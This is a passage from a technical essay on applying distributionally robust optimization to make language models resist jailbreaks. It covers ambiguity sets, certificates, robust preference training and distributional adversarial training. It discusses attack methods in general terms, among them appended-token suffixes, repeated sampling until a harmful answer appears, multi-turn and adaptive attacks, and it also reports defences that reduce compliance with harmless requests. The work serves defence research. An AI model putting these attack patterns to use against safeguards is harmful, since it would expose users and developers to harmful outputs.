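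If the ambiguity set contains every distribution over the three types, the worst one consists entirely of translations, and the rate is 80%. Kuhn and colleagues point out that such a set always gives the same answer as ordinary robust optimization. To get a less pessimistic answer, the developer has to say which distributions are plausible.

### Distributions that share given averages

A moment set fixes some averages and leaves everything else open:

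$$\mathcal{P} = \{P : \mathbb{E}_P[f(Z)] \in \mathcal{F}\}$$

Here $f$ lists the quantities to average and $\mathcal{F}$ contains the permitted values. The loader who trusted only the average weight and the range of each crate was using a moment set.

Suppose a plain request takes a user one minute, a role-play two minutes and a translation six, and the developer knows only that the average is 1.1 minutes. Among all mixes with that average, the worst is 98% plain requests and 2% translations, which has a failure rate of 2.6%. If the developer also knows the average squared time, the set contains only the logged mix, because the two averages and the requirement that the probabilities sum to one determine all three probabilities.

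Real attacks come in far more than three types, so a few averages rule out much less. Kuhn and colleagues note that very different distributions can have identical moments, so a moment set can still include implausible distributions no matter how much data the developer collects. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, call it curious to assume that someone knows certain moments exactly and nothing else. Their example is a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. In the worst-case distribution, demand takes just two values, and the order chosen to guard against it does badly in more likely scenarios.

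### Distributions within a divergence

The other two families start from a reference distribution $\hat P$, such as the log, and include everything within some radius of it. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a finite list of types it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,\hat P) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{\hat p_i}$$

If $\hat p_i$ is zero and $p_i$ is not, the divergence is infinite. A KL ball of any finite radius therefore excludes every distribution that gives some probability to translations. The worst distribution in the ball can only shift probability from plain requests to role-plays, so the failure rate never exceeds 10%. It reaches 10% at a radius of $\log 10$, about 2.3, and stays there at larger radii.

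The developer can include translations in the ambiguity set by giving them a small reference probability. If $\hat P$ moves 0.1% of the probability from plain requests to translations, a radius of 0.37 is large enough to include a distribution in which translations make up 10%. But this only works for types of attack that someone has thought of or that a generator of training attacks has produced.

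A KL ball is better suited to a weakness on a few requests already in the data. In the earlier example with 1,000 harmful requests, attacks always succeeded on 10 of them, for an average loss of 1%. A KL ball of radius 0.1 around the uniform distribution allows enough extra weight on those 10 to raise the average loss to 8%, and a radius of 4.6 allows enough to raise it to 100%. Training against such a ball therefore focuses on the requests where the model's loss is highest.

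Swapping the arguments gives a set that can include distributions with types that $\hat P$ lacks, because $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P,P)$ stays finite for them. Kuhn and colleagues call this ball a likelihood set, since for discrete data it contains the distributions under which the observed log is likely enough. Suppose the log has 1,000 independent entries and no translations. If translations made up 0.3% of requests, such a log would still occur about 5% of the time, so a likelihood set of radius 0.003 includes that possibility. Moving 0.3% of the probability from plain requests to translations raises the failure rate to 2.1%. This radius accounts for sampling error, but not for a rise in translations if someone publishes a translation jailbreak next month.

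Gao and Kleywegt object that a likelihood set lets the same amount of probability move to any unseen point, however extreme. They illustrate a related problem with a low-contrast copy of a photograph, produced by a poor camera. The decision-maker wants a ball around the copy's histogram of grey levels that contains the true histogram. The KL divergence between the copy's histogram and the true one is 5.05, but it is only 2.33 for a picture that is nearly black. Any KL ball large enough to include the true picture must therefore also include the black one. This happens because KL divergence compares how common each grey level is in the two pictures but ignores how similar different grey levels are.

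### Distributions within a transport distance

The Wasserstein distance takes similarity into account by charging for each move. Let $c(z,z_0)$ be the cost of moving one unit of probability from input $z_0$ to input $z$. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns one distribution into the other:

$$W_c(P,\hat P) = \inf_{M}\; \mathbb{E}_{M}[c(Z,Z_0)]$$

Each plan $M$ is a joint distribution in which $Z$ follows $P$ and $Z_0$ follows $\hat P$. In the photograph example, the transport cost is the difference between grey levels. The true picture is 30.7 from the copy and the black one is 84.0 from it, so a ball centred on the copy with a radius between those two distances contains the true picture but not the black one.

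A Wasserstein ball can also give probability to inputs that the log lacks. If any change of type costs 1, a radius of 0.1 lets a tenth of the probability move from plain requests to translations:

$$0.80\times1\% + 0.10\times10\% + 0.10\times80\% = 9.8\%$$

| Ambiguity set around the log | Radius | Worst average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.1 | 3.3% |
| KL | 1 | 7.2% |
| KL | 2.3 or more | 10% |
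| Wasserstein, every change costs 1 | 0.1 | 9.8% |
| Wasserstein, every change costs 1 | 0.5 | 41.4% |
| Wasserstein, every change costs 1 | 1 or more | 80% |

The radii of the two families measure different things, so rows with the same radius aren't comparable. The Wasserstein figures also depend on the transport costs. If the cost of reaching a translation is 5 instead of 1, a radius of 0.1 lets only 2% of the probability move there, and the worst rate is 3.5%.

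### The duality result and its certificate

Searching over all distributions in a Wasserstein ball looks hopeless. Sinha and colleagues use a duality theorem that replaces it with a search over inputs and a single number $\gamma$:

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[L(\theta,Z)] \;=\; \inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\phi_\gamma(\theta,Z_0)]\Big\}$$

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta,z_0) = \sup_{z}\,\{L(\theta,z) - \gamma\, c(z,z_0)\}$$

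The left side is the worst expected loss within radius $\rho$. On the right, $\gamma$ is a penalty per unit of transport. The function $\phi_\gamma$ is the most an attacker starting from $z_0$ can gain after subtracting that penalty, and $\gamma\rho$ is the penalty for using the whole transport budget.

One half of the theorem is easy to prove. By the definition of $\phi_\gamma$, the loss at $z$ is at most $\phi_\gamma(\theta,z_0) + \gamma c(z,z_0)$. Averaging over any plan that costs at most $\rho$ gives

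$$\mathbb{E}_P[L(\theta,Z)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\phi_\gamma(\theta,Z_0)] + \gamma\rho$$

So every $\gamma$ gives a valid upper bound. The harder half of the proof shows that the best $\gamma$ gives the exact value.

In the three-type example with $\rho=0.1$, setting $\gamma=1$ makes the penalty for every move exceed the resulting increase in the failure rate. The bound is then $0.1+0.019$, or 11.9%, which is valid but loose. At $\gamma=0.79$, the penalty for moving from a plain request to a translation equals the increase in the failure rate, which is 79 percentage points. The bound is then $0.079+0.019$, exactly the 9.8% found above.

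When the developer has only $n$ samples from the true distribution $P_0$, Sinha and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[L(\theta,Z)] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[\phi_\gamma(\theta,Z_0)] + \epsilon_n(t)$$

for all $\theta$, $\rho$ and $\gamma$ at once. The last term covers sampling error. It grows with the square root of the number of weights divided by $n$, and they concede that it may be too large for security-critical uses. With billions of weights it would probably exceed any useful bound. A developer can avoid most of it by finishing training, fixing $\gamma$ and then evaluating $\phi_\gamma$ on fresh requests. For a loss between 0 and 1 and 1,000 independent requests, Hoeffding's inequality adds about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence.

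All of this requires the true value of $\phi_\gamma$. If a search misses the best $z$, the computed bound is too low and certifies nothing. This is why Sinha and colleagues need a smooth loss. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12 K z^2$, which curves upwards at rate $K$, the starting point is zero and the transport cost is $\tfrac12 z^2$. The attacker then maximises $\tfrac12(K-\gamma)z^2$. If $\gamma > K$, this function has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find. If $\gamma < K$, the attacker gains more the further they move from zero. More generally, when the loss never curves by more than $K$ and $\gamma$ exceeds $K$, gradient steps find the maximum quickly. A large $\gamma$ also keeps the attacker close to the starting point, so the exact method works for modest radii.

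In their experiment with handwritten digits, they replaced ReLUs with smooth units, and the penalised loss had a single peak for 98% of the training images. The network still classified at least 99% of ordinary test images correctly, and it resisted small perturbations better than networks trained by other methods. It did worse than some of those networks against large perturbations, where the guarantee no longer holds and the method is a heuristic like the others.

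The duality doesn't require smoothness. Gao and Kleywegt prove it for any complete, separable metric space, which includes the set of all finite texts with edit distance. But for text, computing $\phi_\gamma$ requires maximizing over every possible prompt, which is the search problem that duality was supposed to avoid.

A certificate for individual prompts gets around this. Suppose attackers can only add tokens to the end of a request, the cost is the number of tokens added, and erase-and-check blocks every addition of up to $d$ tokens. An attack then succeeds only if it costs at least $d+1$, so $\phi_\gamma \le \max(0,\,1-\gamma(d+1))$. Setting $\gamma = 1/(d+1)$ gives

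$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[L(\theta,Z)] \le \frac{\rho}{d+1}$$

With $d=20$ and an average of one added token per request, at most 4.8% of attacks succeed. If the filter misses 8% of plain requests, the bound rises to 12.8%. If attackers add 20 tokens on average, the bound is too high to be useful.

### Adversarial training puts a limit on every move

The formula that Mądry and colleagues wrote for image classifiers is a special case of this. Make every move within distance $\epsilon$ free and every longer move infinitely expensive:

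$$c(z,z_0) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d(z,z_0)\le\epsilon\\ \infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A plan with a finite cost can then never move anything further than $\epsilon$. The worst plan moves each input to the most damaging point it can reach, so

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[L(\theta,Z)] = \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\Big[\max_{d(z,Z_0)\le\epsilon}L(\theta,z)\Big]$$

The right side is the per-input adversarial loss. Continuous adversarial training of language models has this form too, with $d$ measuring the largest shift of any word vector.

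In the three-type example with distances of 1, a limit $\epsilon$ on each move leaves the failure rate at 1.9% if $\epsilon$ is below 1 and raises it to 80% if $\epsilon$ is larger. A limit on the average move allows failure rates in between, because a few requests can move far while the rest stay where they are. It also lets the attacker concentrate the movement where it does the most harm. Sinha and colleagues show that, for the same cost function and the same $\rho$, the worst-case loss is never lower under the average limit than under the per-input limit.

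### What is the distance between two prompts?

The developer has to choose $c$, and no choice is obvious for text. A translated harmful request should be close to the original, because an attacker can translate it in a few seconds. Harmless requests should be far from harmful ones. Otherwise, the worst distribution includes harmless questions that count as attacks, and the model learns to refuse them.

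As explained earlier, neither the number of edits nor the distance between word embeddings meets both conditions. A distance based on meaning handles translations better, but it tends to place a question about how a poison works close to a question about how to use it, because both are on the same topic.

Sinha and colleagues keep labels fixed by adding an infinite cost for changing one:

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = c_x(x,x') + \infty\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y\neq y'\}$$

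Keeping the label fixed works for images, where a tiny change leaves an 8 looking like an 8. In text, the words can change into something harmless while the label stays "harmful". Excluding such cases requires relabelling every new text, in practice with an automated judge. The judge's mistakes then become part of the ambiguity set. The inner maximisation would select harmless questions that the judge labels harmful and the model answers, and the model shouldn't learn to refuse these.

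Gao and Kleywegt suggest that distance can reflect how likely someone is to observe one value when the truth is another. For prompts, $c(x',x)$ could be the effort it would take a person who wants the answer to $x$ to ask for it as $x'$. It would be small for a translation and infinite for most harmless questions, since their answers are no use to this person. The function $c$ need not be symmetric, and Gao and Kleywegt note that many of their results hold without symmetry.

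I think this is the right notion of distance in principle, but nobody can look up its values. The developer would have to estimate how much effort every method of attack takes, including methods nobody has invented yet. The line between harmless and harmful questions is also unclear, because an attacker can split a harmful project into questions that are each harmless.

### Robust alignment in 2025 and 2026

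Several groups have applied DRO to the stage of training that teaches a language model which answers people prefer. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. They worry that a model's users may have different preferences from the people who rated its answers. Their ambiguity set is centered on the distribution of whole training records, each containing a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, classifies their method as an explicit DRO formulation.

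The KL version gives record $i$, with loss $\ell_i$, a weight proportional to $\exp(\ell_i/\tau)$. With $\tau=0.05$, a record whose loss is 0.1 higher counts 7.4 times as much. The Wasserstein version adds a penalty for how sharply the loss changes when the record changes slightly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \rho\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_z \ell(z;\theta)\|^2}$$

The gradient penalty approximates the worst case when the ambiguity set has a small radius. A gradient describes small shifts in a continuous representation, so the penalty offers no clear protection against attacks that switch to another language.

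Xu and colleagues also prove that, for a simplified class of models, the estimation error in the robust weights shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. At these rates, halving the error takes sixteen times as much data instead of four. The theorem doesn't bound the harm the model can do.

In one experiment, small models were trained on preferences that favoured fearful text, and the evaluation was then shifted towards anger. Ordinary DPO did much worse after the shift, while both robust versions stayed stable. On general benchmarks, the KL version with $\tau=0.005$ raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's instruction-following score from 0.62 to 0.72 and its mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.24, but its multistep reasoning score fell from 0.44 to 0.34. With ordinary DPO, the 8-billion model did worse at mathematics than a 3-billion one, so some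 of the gain may come from avoiding damage that DPO did.

In *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model produces answers and learns from a score based on human preferences. They split each answer into at most eight spans, cutting at tokens to which the model had assigned low probability, and put the ambiguity set around the distribution of spans. One version uses the KL divergence, and the other uses the $\chi^2$ divergence, for which the worst expected loss is at most the mean loss plus $\sqrt\rho$ standard deviations. Both versions put more weight on the spans where the model does badly.

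| Test, accuracy in % | Standard method | $\chi^2$ version | KL version |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 73.2 | 78.7 | 77.3 |
| The same in Spanish | 66.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Competition mathematics | 18.0 | 22.4 | 18.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 26.3 | 27.3 | 26.3 |

Training took about 16% longer. Each figure comes from a single training run, and with 500 competition problems, even a gain of 4.4 points could be due to chance. The gains were small on the Spanish test, which is the closest to an unseen type of attack. The theory would predict this, because both sets can only reweight spans the model has already produced.

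Putting too much weight on the worst cases can also make training worse. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* that under a KL set, a few mislabelled records with very large losses can dominate training. They multiply each loss by an estimate of how closely the record resembles answers that people preferred, then apply the KL formula. On a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, this raised DPO's win rate from 72.9% to 75.4% for a Llama model, but only from 74.8% to 75.4% for a Mistral model, where another robust method reached 77.8%.

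None of these experiments measures resistance to jailbreaks. Jin and colleagues describe defences against adversarial prompts as a separate line of work and list the lack of guarantees against worst-case safety failures as a limitation. The results therefore support DRO for handling changes in users and tasks. The evidence on jailbreaks comes from adversarial training, which is the Wasserstein case that limits how far each example can move. One could test the other sets directly by leaving one type of attack out of the training data and measuring how often that attack succeeds after training.

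### When the attackers react

A more basic objection is that attackers respond to the defence, so an ambiguity set has no fixed distribution to surround. Suppose the developer in the three-type example can make only one improvement. Model A cuts failures on role-plays to 1%, and model B cuts failures on translations to 20%.

| Model | Failure rate on the logged mix | Failure rate if role-players switch to whatever works best |
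|---|---|---|
| Current | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| A, trained against role-plays | 1.0% | 8.9% |
| B, trained against translations | 1.9% | 2.9% |

A looks better on the log. But the role-players may have stuck with role-play because it worked often enough. If A makes them look for another method, the actual failure rate rises from 1.9% to 8.9%.

A fixed ambiguity set can handle this kind of reaction, because the maximum over distributions comes after the choice of model. The Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1, with every change counted as a distance of 1, contains the switch to translations. The worst rate in the ball is 8.9% for A and 3.8% for B, so the developer picks B without predicting what the role-players will do.

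A fixed set doesn't work as well when the defence changes how many attackers there are or what they can do. The reply is to let the set depend on the decision:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}(\theta)}\;\mathbb{E}_P[L(\theta,Z)]$$

Here $\theta$ can include the rules for using the model as well as its weights. Suppose a share $s(\theta)$ of harmful requests come from people who choose the best attack, while the rest are plain. With $s=10\%$, the current model's worst rate is 8.9%. If an identity check drives away half of these attackers, they send 5 of every 95 remaining requests, and the worst rate falls to 5.2%, although the model is no better at refusing. A fixed ambiguity set does not capture this improvement. Advertising a model as unbreakable may instead raise $s$ by attracting people who want to prove otherwise.

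The drawback is that the developer has to forecast how attackers will respond to a model they haven't seen. Retraining on each new log avoids the forecast, but the process may never converge. A developer who could train against role-plays or encodings, but not both, would keep switching between them forever, because users would turn to whichever attack the new model was weak against.

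## When the attacker is described wrongly

Every guarantee so far requires the attack, or the distribution of attacks, to belong to a stated set. Misspecification means that the attacker in use differs from the one assumed in training. If the actual attack or distribution falls outside the set, the developer has no guarantee, and the robust choice can do worse than an option the method rejected.

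### One kilogram outside the set

Suppose the loader now thinks each crate weighs between 90 and 116 kg. Nine crates then weigh at most 1,044 kg, within the plane's limit of 1,050 kg, so the worst loss is 1 unit for the crate left behind. Loading eight has a worst loss of 2. Loading all ten can overload the plane, which is a loss of 3. The robust choice is therefore to load nine.

| Weight of every crate | Loss with nine crates | Loss with eight crates |
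|---|---|---|
| 116 kg, inside the set | 1 | 2 |
| 117 kg, outside the set | 4 | 2 |

At 117 kg each, nine crates weigh 1,053 kg and the plane has to turn back. Eight crates are safe until each weighs more than 131 kg, but the loader's criterion for choosing did not count that extra margin.

Long, Sim and Zhou (2022), in *Robust Satisficing*, make this explicit. If $\tau$ is the guaranteed loss, the robust problem requires

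$$\ell(x,z)\le\tau \;\text{ for } z\in\mathcal{U}, \qquad \ell(x,z)\le+\infty \;\text{ for } z\notin\mathcal{U}$$

The second condition rules nothing out. A planner optimising under these conditions will give up any amount of protection outside the set for a small gain inside it, as the loader did by taking the ninth crate.

For linear constraints, the extra protection beyond the set described earlier often makes up for this. With 200 independent deviations, each uniform over its range, a budget of $\Gamma = 33.9$ keeps the failure rate below 1%. Yet a bound in *Robust Conic Satisficing* (Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim, 2021) implies that the deviations fall inside the budgeted set at most 0.03% of the time. A language model's loss isn't linear, and Ramachandra and colleagues warn that for such losses the guarantee can shrink to the probability that the data are inside the set.

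### The wrong kind of attack

A developer can describe the attacker wrongly in at least four ways:

| Error | What the developer assumed | What the model meets |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of attack | Text added to an English request | The same request in another language |
| Effort | One attempt | 1,000 attempts |
| Access | One message | A conversation |
| Reaction | Attacks collected before training | Attacks designed against the finished model |

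Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, give a formal account of the first row. Let $S(x)$ be the set of attacks on input $x$ that the developer trains against, and $T(x)$ a larger set that the attacker can really use. Write $R_S$ and $R_T$ for the average worst-case losses over the two sets. Since $T$ contains $S$, $R_T$ is at least as large as $R_S$, and the question is by how much. Dai and colleagues prove that

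$$R_T(\theta) - R_S(\theta) \;\le\; C\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{z,z'\in T(x)}\|h(z)-h(z')\|\Big]$$

where $h(z)$ is the model's internal representation of $z$ and $C$ limits how fast the loss can change as that representation changes. The proof is short. The unaltered input belongs to $S(x)$, so the gap is at most the extra loss that an attacker can cause by moving away from it within $T(x)$. That extra loss can't exceed $C$ times the distance the representation moves.

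The developer can't compute the right-hand side without knowing $T$, but can measure how far representations move within $S$. This measurement helps only if some function converts it into a limit on movement within $T$ for every network that training might produce. Dai and colleagues show that such a function exists for a class of linear representations when the sets are balls of different sizes and shapes. No such function exists when $S$ contains only the original input, because the movement within $S$ is then always zero.

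The same argument applies to translations. A sufficiently flexible network could give every point in a small ball around an English request the same representation and still represent the French version in any way at all. Training inside the ball therefore can't guarantee anything about the French version. Real networks may generalise better, but we would need evidence about the network to know.

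In experiments with image classifiers, a network trained against one kind of small change classified 66.65% of test images correctly under that kind of attack. When the attacker could also use several other kinds, which the network had not been trained against, this fell to 0.33%. Adding a penalty for movement within $S$ raised the second figure only to 11.77% and left the first about the same, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.49% to 85.21%.

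### The wrong amount of effort

The developer may have described the attacks correctly and still have assumed too few attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.1\%$, a single test will almost always end in a refusal. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63%, and over 3,000 it is 95%.

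An attacker can get a harmful answer by repeating a request without disguising it. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a researcher sent each of 50 harmful requests to a model 100 times at its standard randomness setting. About 42% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. This was an informal count based on one person's judgement, and automated judges disagreed sharply with each other about the same answers.

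Hu and colleagues ran a longer test of the same kind, drawing 1,000 answers to each of 100 plain requests. Llama-3-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 33 of the requests before continuous adversarial training and to none afterward. That is a real improvement, but for any single request, 1,000 refusals in a row show only that the chance of a harmful answer is below about 0.3% per attempt, with 95% confidence. If the chance were 0.03%, an attacker who tried 10,000 times would still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

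The figure of 63% depends on every request having the same chance of success per attempt. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the chance vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, and uses this to predict success over many attempts from a small number. If the average is still 0.1%, an attacker succeeds within 1,000 attempts on 50% of requests with Beta parameters 1 and 999, and on 21% with parameters 0.1 and 99.9, which concentrate the risk in fewer requests. For a given average, such variation always lowers the overall success rate under blind repetition, because many attempts go to requests on which the model is already weak or almost never fails.

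The chance that at least one attempt succeeds also depends on how the attempts are related. Near-duplicates tend to fail together, while an attacker who learns from refusals can avoid repeating a failure. If we know only that each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds could be anything from 0.1% to 100%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends that testers choose the numbers of attempts in advance, report the success rate at each, and state how varied the attempts were.

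### Wrong access and wrong reaction

Erase-and-check with $d=20$ protects against 20 tokens added to the end of one harmful request. If the developer checks each message separately, an attacker can send five messages with 20 chosen tokens in each. The certificate for one message doesn't cover the resulting context, which contains 100 of the attacker's tokens along with the model's earlier replies.

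In a conversation, the attacker chooses a policy $\pi$, a rule for what to send next given the replies so far. Sending one prompt $z$ and stopping is one such policy, so

$$\max_{z} L(\theta,z) \;\le\; \max_{\pi} L(\theta,\pi)$$

An upper bound on the left side doesn't limit the right side. *EvalSafetyGap* similarly warns against combining single-attempt, repeated-attempt and multi-turn success rates into one curve unless the attacks, judges and sampling rules are the same. The description can also get the attacker's access wrong. Someone with a copy of the weights can retrain the model, which is an attack that no set of prompts includes.

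A developer may also make a wrong assumption about reaction, knowing exactly what attackers can do but misjudging when they choose their attacks. Attackers who can study the finished model choose last. In 2025, researchers adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and exceeded 90% success against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

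In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li measured the effect of feedback on a language model attacker. In each of 21 scenarios, the attacker had up to 15 rounds and could change its approach after each of the defender's replies, while the defender treated every round as a new interaction. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round. Over all 15 rounds, they succeeded 8.3% to 19.0% of the time, depending on the defender. Some of the increase comes from repetition, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time. The results show that a one-round test is misleading, but not how much of the increase comes from adaptation.

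They also show how much test results depend on the choice of attacker. Pooling three attacking models uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single model found. Two defenders had similar overall attack success rates, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% for GPT-5.4, but in one scenario the rates were 60% and 7%. For an attacker who could choose the scenario, the 60% rate would matter more than the overall rate.

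### Training on a better sample of prompts

Hu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the requests used in training. Let $q$ be the distribution of prompts and harmful answers in natural language. They distinguish the population robust risk, which is an average over $q$, from the empirical robust risk, which is an average over $n$ training examples:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{emp}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\delta}L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)$$

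Training doesn't compute even the second quantity exactly, because the search for $\delta$ can miss the maximum. If $\mathcal{R}_{\text{found}}$ is the average loss that the search finds, then

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}-\mathcal{R}_{\text{found}} = (\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}-\mathcal{R}_{\text{emp}}) + (\mathcal{R}_{\text{emp}}-\mathcal{R}_{\text{found}})$$

The first difference comes from a poor sample of requests, the second from a weak search. Earlier methods mostly worked on the search.

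A harmful request reworded in the past tense can be described as an attack outside the ball around the original request, which makes it the wrong kind of attack in Dai and colleagues' sense. It can just as well be described as a request from $q$ that was missing from the training data. Hu and colleagues choose the second description, which turns the problem of a badly chosen set into a sampling problem that more data can help with. But $q$ describes text as people naturally write it, and attackers can write something else.

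Their method, distributional adversarial training, runs the usual embedding attack around each prompt that their diffusion language model generates. The earlier bound on the error from an imperfect model of attack prompts, $2M\varepsilon$, has a short proof. For a fixed harmful answer, the expected values of a loss between $-M$ and $M$ under two distributions of prompts differ by at most $2M$ times the total variation distance between them. Averaging that distance over harmful answers gives $\varepsilon$.

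If the loss is 1 when an attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, subtracting one half makes $M = \tfrac12$, so the error is at most $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the actual failure rate could therefore be 10 percentage points higher than the rate measured with the generator. Using only 100 harmful answers would add sampling error.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B this way and tested them on 100 harmful behaviours from a public benchmark. Four of the tests used familiar classes of attack: searched suffixes, rewriting by another model, random alterations of the text, and plain repetition. The fifth used natural-language prompts from a generative model. A behaviour counted as broken if an automated judge marked any answer as harmful. The results for Llama-3-8B, in per cent, were:

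| Training | Worst of the four familiar classes | Generated prompts | Any of the five | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 13 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Latent adversarial training | 15 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 56 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| MixAT with searched suffixes | 4 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Generated prompts without embedding attacks | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
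| Distributional adversarial training | 8 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

The earlier defences mostly held against familiar attacks, but each failed on 77% to 94% of behaviours against the generated prompts. Circuit breakers, which redirect harmful internal states towards refusal, also failed on 56% against random alterations. With the new method, at least one tested attack succeeded on 36% of behaviours, compared with 77% for the next best defence. With 100 behaviours, this gap is very unlikely to be chance. On Qwen2.5-14B, the rate was 18% for the new method, 75% for MixAT and 93% for continuous training.

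The row without embedding attacks shows why the method needs both parts. Training on generated prompts alone protected the model well against other generated prompts, but the model still failed on 88% of behaviours under random alterations.

Two further experiments suggest that the quality of the sample matters. Raising the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of generated attacks from 54% to 22%. In the other experiment, with models matched for compliance, training on the 16 most effective prompts out of 1,000 left 22% of behaviours vulnerable, while training on the 16 least effective left 61%. Training on one effective prompt per behaviour also worked better than training on sixteen ineffective ones.

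However, the hardest test uses the same kind of generator that supplied the training prompts. Against the familiar classes of attack, the new method did about as well as continuous training, so nearly all of its advantage is against attacks that resemble its own training data. Other training sets showed the same pattern, and a different generator might expose a new weakness. The tests also omit translations and past-tense rewordings, the failures that motivated the work.

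The models also complied with fewer harmless requests on XSTest. Compliance fell from 66.0% to 46.4% for Llama-3-8B, the same as with continuous training. For Qwen2.5-14B it fell from 74.8% to 46.4%, compared with 54.4% for continuous training and 38.8% for MixAT. The high score for circuit breakers isn't comparable, because their training data included XSTest. These figures also aren't comparable with those in *MIXAT*, which reports 98.0% for the untrained Llama-3-8B.

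A less visible problem is that the set of attacks may be left undefined. Hu and colleagues set the radius to infinity and limited only the number of search steps, to 20 for Llama-3-8B and 40 for Qwen2.5-14B. They never state explicitly which attacks the model should resist. The search follows a single path from each prompt, and that path changes whenever the weights change. Nobody can tell whether a new prompt is inside the protected set, so nobody can check the first premise of a guarantee.

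### Letting the loss grow with distance

Operations researchers faced a milder version of this problem in communication networks. It would cost too much to keep delays as short during an exceptional surge as on an ordinary day, but losing the extra traffic altogether would be unacceptable. Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski (2006), in *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization*, proposed letting performance get worse in proportion to how far the data are outside their normal range:

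$$\min_{x,\tau}\;\tau \quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(x,z)\le\tau+k\,\mathrm{dist}(z,\mathcal{U}) \;\text{ for every possible } z$$

The planner fixes $k$, the rate at which the loss bound may rise with distance from the set, and minimises $\tau$, the guaranteed loss inside it. An infinite $k$ gives the ordinary robust problem, and $k=0$ requires the same protection everywhere. Ben-Tal, Brekelmans and colleagues call this the globalised robust counterpart in *Globalized robust optimization for nonlinear uncertain inequalities*.

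For the loader, the distance is how many kilograms the heaviest crate weighs above 116 kg. Suppose the loss may grow by at most 0.2 units per kilogram of distance. Nine crates can overload the plane when the heaviest is only 0.67 kg above 116 kg, with a loss of 4, so $\tau$ would have to be about 3.9. Eight crates need only $\tau = 2$, while seven or ten would need 3. The loader therefore takes eight, and the plane no longer turns back at 117 kg. Nine becomes the best choice again only if the loader accepts growth of more than 3 units per kilogram.

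The same idea works for distributions. *Globalized Distributionally Robust Counterpart* (Liu, Chen and Wang, 2021) allows the expected loss to rise by up to $k$ times the distribution's distance from an ambiguity set. For a Wasserstein ball, the only change to the dual problem is that the penalty per unit of transport is capped at $k$, so it usually takes no extra computation.

The developer with plain requests, role-plays and translations had a worst failure rate of 9.8% within a ball of radius 0.1. The best penalty was 0.79, so the developer can promise that failures rise by no more than 79 percentage points per unit of distance outside the ball without raising the guaranteed rate above 9.8%. To promise only 50 points per unit, the developer would have to raise the guaranteed rate to 35%. The model is the same in both cases, but with the smaller slope the bound has to start at 35% to cover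 the 80% failure rate of a log consisting entirely of translations, which is at a distance of 0.9 from the ball ($35 + 0.9\times50 = 80$).

### Fixing a target instead

Robust satisficing, the alternative that Long and colleagues propose, reverses the roles of $\tau$ and $k$. The decision-maker fixes an acceptable loss $\tau$ and minimises the rate at which the loss can exceed it:

$$\min_{x,\,k\ge0}\;k \quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(x,z)\le\tau+k\,\|z-\hat z\| \;\text{ for every possible } z$$

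Here $\hat z$ is the nominal value, and there is no uncertainty set to choose. A loader with a target of 1 unit takes nine crates, and the loss exceeds the target by at most 0.18 units for each kilogram above the labelled 100. With a target of 2 units, the best choice is eight crates, and the rate is just under 0.10.

With attack distributions, $\hat P$ replaces the nominal value:

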